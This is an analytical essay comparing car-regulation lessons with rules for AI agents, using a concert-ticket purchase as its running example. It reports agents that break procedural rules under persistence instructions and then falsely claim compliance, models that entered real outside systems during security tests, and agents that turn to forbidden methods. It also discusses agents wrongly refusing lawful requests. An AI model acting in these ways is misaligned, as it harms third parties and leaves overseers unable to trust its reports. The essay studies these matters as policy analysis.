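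The models also varied widely. With persistence, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, broke 1 percent of the document rules, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, broke 89.7 percent. So a persistent agent can keep to the rules. The averages probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, where most jobs can be done without breaking a rule. They also cover no proprietary models.

The persistence is a design choice. Many makers of agents include an instruction to keep going until the task is finished, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use. The instruction doesn't authorize anyone to skip a required signature. But a maker that has measured the violations the instruction adds in its own product, and keeps it unchanged, has knowingly left them in. A habit that an autonomous vehicle learns from human drivers becomes a designed deviation in the same way.

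An agent that breaks a rule may not tell its employer. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke a rule with persistence but not without it. In 60 of them, about a third, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. Anyone who wants to know how often an agent breaks the rules needs logs of its actions.

### Break-ins that nobody authorized

In the summer of 2026, AI models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9 and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. The testers had approved attacks on simulated targets, but the owners of the real systems had not approved any, and nobody at Anthropic had decided that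 the models should enter those systems.

These were failures, not designed deviations, since a correctly configured test would have kept the models away from other people's computers. Anthropic only partly blamed the configuration. It also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on another incident, in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI chose to make the agents persistent, but it didn't choose the break-in. An investigator would have to distinguish between the two, just as they would have to distinguish Waymo's assertive driving style from its cars' illegal passing of school buses.

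### What public law adds

An agent can't pay a fine, so ordinary law applies to the people and companies behind it. A business that uses an agent to send unlawful marketing emails is still responsible for them. These laws are mostly enforced after someone breaks them, and they don't specify how reliably a developer's model must refuse to break them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but it doesn't require general-purpose AI models to be approved before release, as cars must be. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its market access and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. This system is closer to American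 car recalls than to European type approval.

The Act bans some practices in advance, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, covers the wider risks of general-purpose models. It has each company define the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that level. But no European rule limits how often an agent may ignore an employer's procedure or a website's terms, so there is no legal maximum to compare with a violation rate of 43.6 percent.

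China comes closer to setting numerical limits in advance. Companies there must register public chatbots with the authorities, and a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of test questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of acceptable ones. The standard covers what a model says, but not what an agent does with a bank account or a server. No regulator seems to have set comparable limits on agents' actions.

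The test incidents may show how far the Commission's new powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine the agent a company sells but might have no power over the test in which a model broke into someone else's computer.

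## Which lessons from cars apply to general AI agents?

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy four concert tickets. The seller's terms ban automated purchases and limit each customer to four tickets, and its website enforces that limit on each account. The agent buys four. She then asks for six more, which the agent could get only by opening extra accounts under other names.

A ticket seller can waive its own terms, but not the federal law that protects the technology enforcing its purchasing limits. The *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, forbids "any person" to circumvent a technological control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchasing limits. It covers events at venues with more than 200 seats and has exceptions for investigating violations and for security research, but none for someone buying tickets for a group of friends.

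The woman could not avoid the Act by opening the accounts herself. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss a case against resellers who had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. The resellers had argued that the Act didn't apply because they used no bots (Koenig 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). The Act can apply even if the control isn't particularly robust, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce the Act, and National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act* gives a maximum fine of $53,088 per violation.

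Her first order, for four tickets, is probably only a breach of contract. In the closest case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant broke Amazon's terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

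On August 4 a federal appeals court lifted that injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website under the federal anti-hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. But the court said that Amazon could regulate its users' access through its terms of service, so a ticket seller could presumably still hold the woman to its ban on automated purchases.

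### Five lessons from cars

Legal scholars have mostly compared AI agents with cars in passing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that driving law combines licensing in advance with liability afterwards, and that rules for AI agents could do the same. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) mentions traffic cameras to show that people dislike strict enforcement. Neither work discusses rolling stops or speed offsets, so the five lessons below are inferences from the car cases.

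**Separating the ceiling, the default and the user's choice** works for agents too. A ceiling could stop the agent from ever opening accounts to get round a purchase limit. For the first order, the default could be to stop and tell the woman that the terms ban automated purchases, and she could then choose to go ahead and risk losing the tickets. Tesla's offset needed one ceiling, but an agent that shops, prepares tax returns and writes software faces so many rules that it might need thousands. Developers would have to set ceilings for broad kinds of conduct, such as defeating a technical control, and some of those ceilings would block harmless actions.

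**Users should not be able to consent for third parties.** This lesson transfers best because it doesn't depend on anything specific to cars. A driver who picks Mad Max can't accept a risk on a cyclist's behalf, and the woman buying tickets can't waive a protection that Congress gave to other fans. But even her first four tickets leave four other people without seats, and nobody thinks she needs their consent. The lesson covers only harms that people have a right not to suffer, so somebody still has to work out which harms those are.

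**Return to compliance at each start.** Tesla's European offset resets to zero each time the car starts, but an agent may have no obvious start. It can run for weeks, remember old instructions and pass work to other agents. It would make more sense for a permission to end with the task. If the woman lets the agent ignore one seller's ban on automated purchases, her permission should lapse once it has the tickets and not extend to the next website. UN Regulation 171 similarly makes drivers decide about speeding one road at a time. The drawback is that users will be asked more questions, and people who are asked too many approve everything.

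**There should be a record of who chose what.** Keeping one should be easier with agents than with cars, because the software already handles most instructions and commands as text. A log could show whether the woman asked for extra accounts or only said "get me ten tickets". The agent's own report isn't enough, since some of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested falsely claimed to have complied. A complete log would also contain private messages and payment details, so it would need rules about who can read it.

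**Companies should be able to withdraw a behavior everywhere at once.** Tesla removed the rolling stop with a software update. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can act faster because its customers have nothing to install. It could block the agent from creating accounts on ticket sites with a few lines of ordinary code outside the model. Removing a model's general tendency to get around limits is harder. Tesla had a similar problem after it deleted the rolling stop feature, when its later neural networks rolled over stop lines.

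### Where the comparison breaks down

A car at 33 km/h in a 30 zone is 3 km/h over the limit, but no such measurement shows whether the agent "circumvents" a control if the woman's sister lends her an account. The law's purpose may also support a different answer from its text. According to the FTC, Congress was responding to software that bought up the best seats for resale at inflated prices. An agent that followed this purpose might help a group of friends, while one that followed the text would refuse.

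Deciding what an agent should do when good lawyers would disagree is probably harder than getting it to read law. OpenAI's o3 model was already earning A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, according to the Lawfare proceedings, and newer models are more capable. For disputed questions, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule if no one bribed the judge or hid evidence.

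A prediction of this kind is a probability, so somebody has to decide how much legal risk is acceptable. Suppose agents refuse any action with more than a 10 percent chance of being illegal. If they take a million actions each day that each have a 5 percent chance, they will break the law about 50,000 times daily. The 10 percent threshold works somewhat like a speed offset, but the user may never see it.

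Jurisdiction is simpler for cars as well. A car is in one country at a time, so Tesla's software can apply the Finnish motorway maximum in Finland. A ticket agent might run on a server in Ireland for a customer in Brazil who wants seats in Chicago. American law is the obvious choice for the purchase limit, but the other two countries may have their own rules on privacy and payments. A developer could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but then one country's legislature would govern customers who can't vote for it. O'Keefe and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that everything in their examples happens within American jurisdiction.

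Police can measure a car's speed without the maker's help, but when an agent breaks a rule, the only outsider able to see it may be a company that profits from it. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics* describes an internal review that allegedly showed five brokers controlling 6,345 accounts and holding 246,407 tickets. *FTC and AGs Rally for Fans in Ticketmaster and Live Nation Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the complaint also cites an internal email admitting that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". The companies allegedly collected fees when brokers bought tickets and again when the brokers resold them.

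If the allegation is true, Ticketmaster had an enforcement tolerance, as British police do for slight speeding, but unlike the police it earned fees from the people breaking its rules. Live Nation is fighting the case. In October 2026 it accused the FTC of distorting the law and punishing Ticketmaster for abuse by scalpers, as Houghton (2026) reported in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*.

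Vehicle law also gives regulators suitable powers. RDW can refuse to approve a function, and NHTSA can seek a recall. The FTC can sue when someone circumvents ticket limits, but it doesn't test shopping agents before people use them.

A recall would do little for an openly released model, because its developer can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss controlling the hardware instead, with AI chips that would run only certified agents, much as Apple controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. They also warn that strict limits on possessing AI agents could create risks of their own. Without such controls, the woman could run an open model at home, and little would stop it except the seller's defenses and her fear of a fine.

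### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want existing law to set many of the limits on what AI agents may do. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If the woman said only "get me ten tickets", it could look for a lawful way to get them but could not decide to open extra accounts.

They contrast this with an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that serves the user. They compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic rules to avoid attracting the police. Suppose the extra tickets are worth $600 more to the woman than they cost, and the fine would be the maximum for one violation. A henchman that considered only money would open the accounts if the chance of a fine was below about 1.1 percent, which it almost certainly is for a single buyer.

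A human assistant told to break the law would have reasons to refuse, such as conscience and the risk of a fine. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, relies on this. Katalina Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that agency law was created on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, the person giving the orders could profit by pushing harm onto others. An AI agent has no money to lose and can't go to prison, so O'Keefe and colleagues want its developers to build the duty into it.

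The proposal is less definite about which laws the agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongful injury to other people. They say it matters much more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. The BOTS Act is a consumer-protection law with civil penalties, so it might not be one of the laws they prioritize, and then even a law-following agent might open the accounts.

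O'Keefe had defended a selective approach in the comments on his earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*. He didn't want AI to follow every law, but he thought the laws worth following were probably numerous and important enough to bother with. A commenter objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But in the ticket order, the woman wants ten seats, and an agent that follows only her preferences has no reason to consider the fans who would miss out.

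O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how strictly an agent should obey the law. They say that, for at least some laws, an agent should "probably not" have to avoid every action it predicts may be unlawful. This leaves room for designed deviations, and somebody would have to decide how far they could go.

On liability, they list duties that a legislature could place on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. One option is to make a company strictly liable if it deploys an agent that is not law-following. In the ticket case, the company offering the agent could then have to pay, even if it had taken reasonable care and the woman had asked for the accounts. Another is to let the other party cancel a contract that an AI henchman has tricked it into making.

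O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about government, where they want agents to pass a test of law-following before deployment because officials often have immunity and lawsuits are a weak deterrent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the same case for a general audience in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. For private companies, O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which advance requirements are justified, but they suggest that developers could at least disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. That would give the woman and the ticket seller a disclosure closer to Tesla's published 10 percent.

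### Leaving it to the user or the developer

One alternative is to let the agent obey its user and hold the user responsible. The Perplexity ruling supports part of this. The EFF, a digital-rights group, had argued that Perplexity's users operate the assistant, and it welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. There is a good case for this position in the first ticket order, because if only the seller could authorize software, it could decide which tools its customers use, including tools that compare its prices with a competitor's.

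But the EFF's argument concerned access to a website under one statute, so it doesn't show that a developer should never answer for what its agent does. Suppose the woman asks for ten tickets and the agent opens the accounts without telling her. Holding only her responsible would be like fining a driver for a speed that a driving profile set. The Lawfare proceedings describe a similar gap in responsibility, in which an AI uses criminal means to carry out an innocent request and blaming the user fully would be unjust.

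The ruling may also not cover more independent agents. The court emphasized that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots when the user gives it a task, and it receives directions from Perplexity's servers. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, warns that beyond some undefined point the software provider will become the legally relevant actor. The levels of driving automation suggest where that point might be. An assistant that works while the woman watches is close to driver assistance, while one that monitors ticket sales for months and buys when it finds a good price is closer to a robotaxi.

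The other alternative is to let the developer decide, which is largely how OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution work now. A developer can correct a rule within days, and it knows its model better than a legislature does. But the developer's customer is the woman, and it has no contract with the fans who lose their seats. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that every legal constraint limits how far an agent can pursue its user's goals, so some buyers will prefer an agent without those constraints.

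Participants in the Lawfare workshop disagreed about whether liability would correct this. Some thought companies would have enough incentive if they were liable for their agents as employers are for employees. Others expected insurers to pay the claims, and noted that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Customers may not insist on safety either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe, and concludes that the prediction has not come true.

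Under all three arrangements, the seller can waive its own terms and only Congress can change the BOTS Act. The arrangements differ in who decides whether the agent goes ahead.

| | Four tickets, despite the ban on automated purchases | Six more, through extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | The user, unless the agent must also obey contract terms. Then only the seller can allow it | Nobody, if the BOTS Act is among the laws the agent must follow. Otherwise the user |
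| Obedience to the user | The user, who answers to the seller | The user, who answers to the FTC or a state |
| Developer discretion | The developer, which can leave the choice to the user | The developer |

### Laws that nobody meant to enforce fully

Law-following AI could make some laws much stricter in practice than legislators intended. Legislators often write a broad rule because it is easy to draft and administer, and don't expect anyone to enforce it in full. In 2015 Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the experiment with 52 programmers, argued that human inefficiency protects people from such laws, and that anyone who automates one part of law enforcement should preserve or increase inefficiency in another.

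The Lawfare proceedings raise the same concern about agents that comply automatically. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and Zurich scrapped a traffic camera after it issued millions in fines. In data protection, automated monitoring could apply rarely enforced rules to websites that regulators had left alone.

Enforcement of the BOTS Act has concentrated on large brokers. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued a company called REPS for allegedly using bots and thousands of accounts to buy 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,000 events, an average of at most 223 per event (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*). Prosecutors have little reason to pursue a woman who wants six tickets, but a law-following agent might refuse her every time.

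One reply is that the agent doesn't punish the woman by refusing. It doesn't fine her, and on Hartzog's principle it shouldn't report her to the FTC either. She could still open the accounts herself and take the legal risk, just as a driver can press the accelerator when the software won't speed. This reply will get weaker if people come to rely on agents for most of what they do online.

A better reply is that past leniency may have depended on rule-breaking taking effort. Suppose 5,000 people each buy four tickets to a stadium concert and would like six more. If 1 percent of them bother to open extra accounts by hand, they take 300 additional seats. If agents make this effortless and half the buyers do it, they take 15,000. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the general point that actions that are harmless when humans take them can become harmful at the speed and scale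 of AI. Phil Goodwin objected on similar grounds to giving automated cars the tolerance that police allow speeding drivers.

Congress could also exempt small purchases for personal use. Developers could then rely on a legal permission instead of unofficial tolerance, although brokers would probably try to split their orders to qualify.

Some rules are unjust or outdated. A blind customer may need an agent to use a badly designed ticket site, and a ban on automated purchases would shut her out. Leaving contract terms off the list of laws agents must follow would solve this for now, but Live Nation wants Congress to prohibit all forms of automated ticket harvesting. Depending on the wording, that could turn the seller's ban into federal law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. People could still break such rules themselves, but that would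 do little for a customer who can't use the site without software.

Refusals can also cause problems when the law is good. An agent that consulted a lawyer about every doubtful purchase would be slow and expensive, and one that guessed would refuse some lawful requests. It might also refuse unfairly, as in the Lawfare proceedings' example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime and denies a man a request it would grant a woman. Testing can find some of these errors. The agent can also limit these problems by refusing only the unlawful part of a request. It could buy the first four tickets, then ask the seller about a group booking or send the woman's friends a link to buy their own.

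Finally, when every agent can be changed at once, a mistake can spread as quickly as a correction. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge with an unusual reading of the law could change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. They suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the United States. A panel would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but it might take longer to stop agents from doing something harmful.
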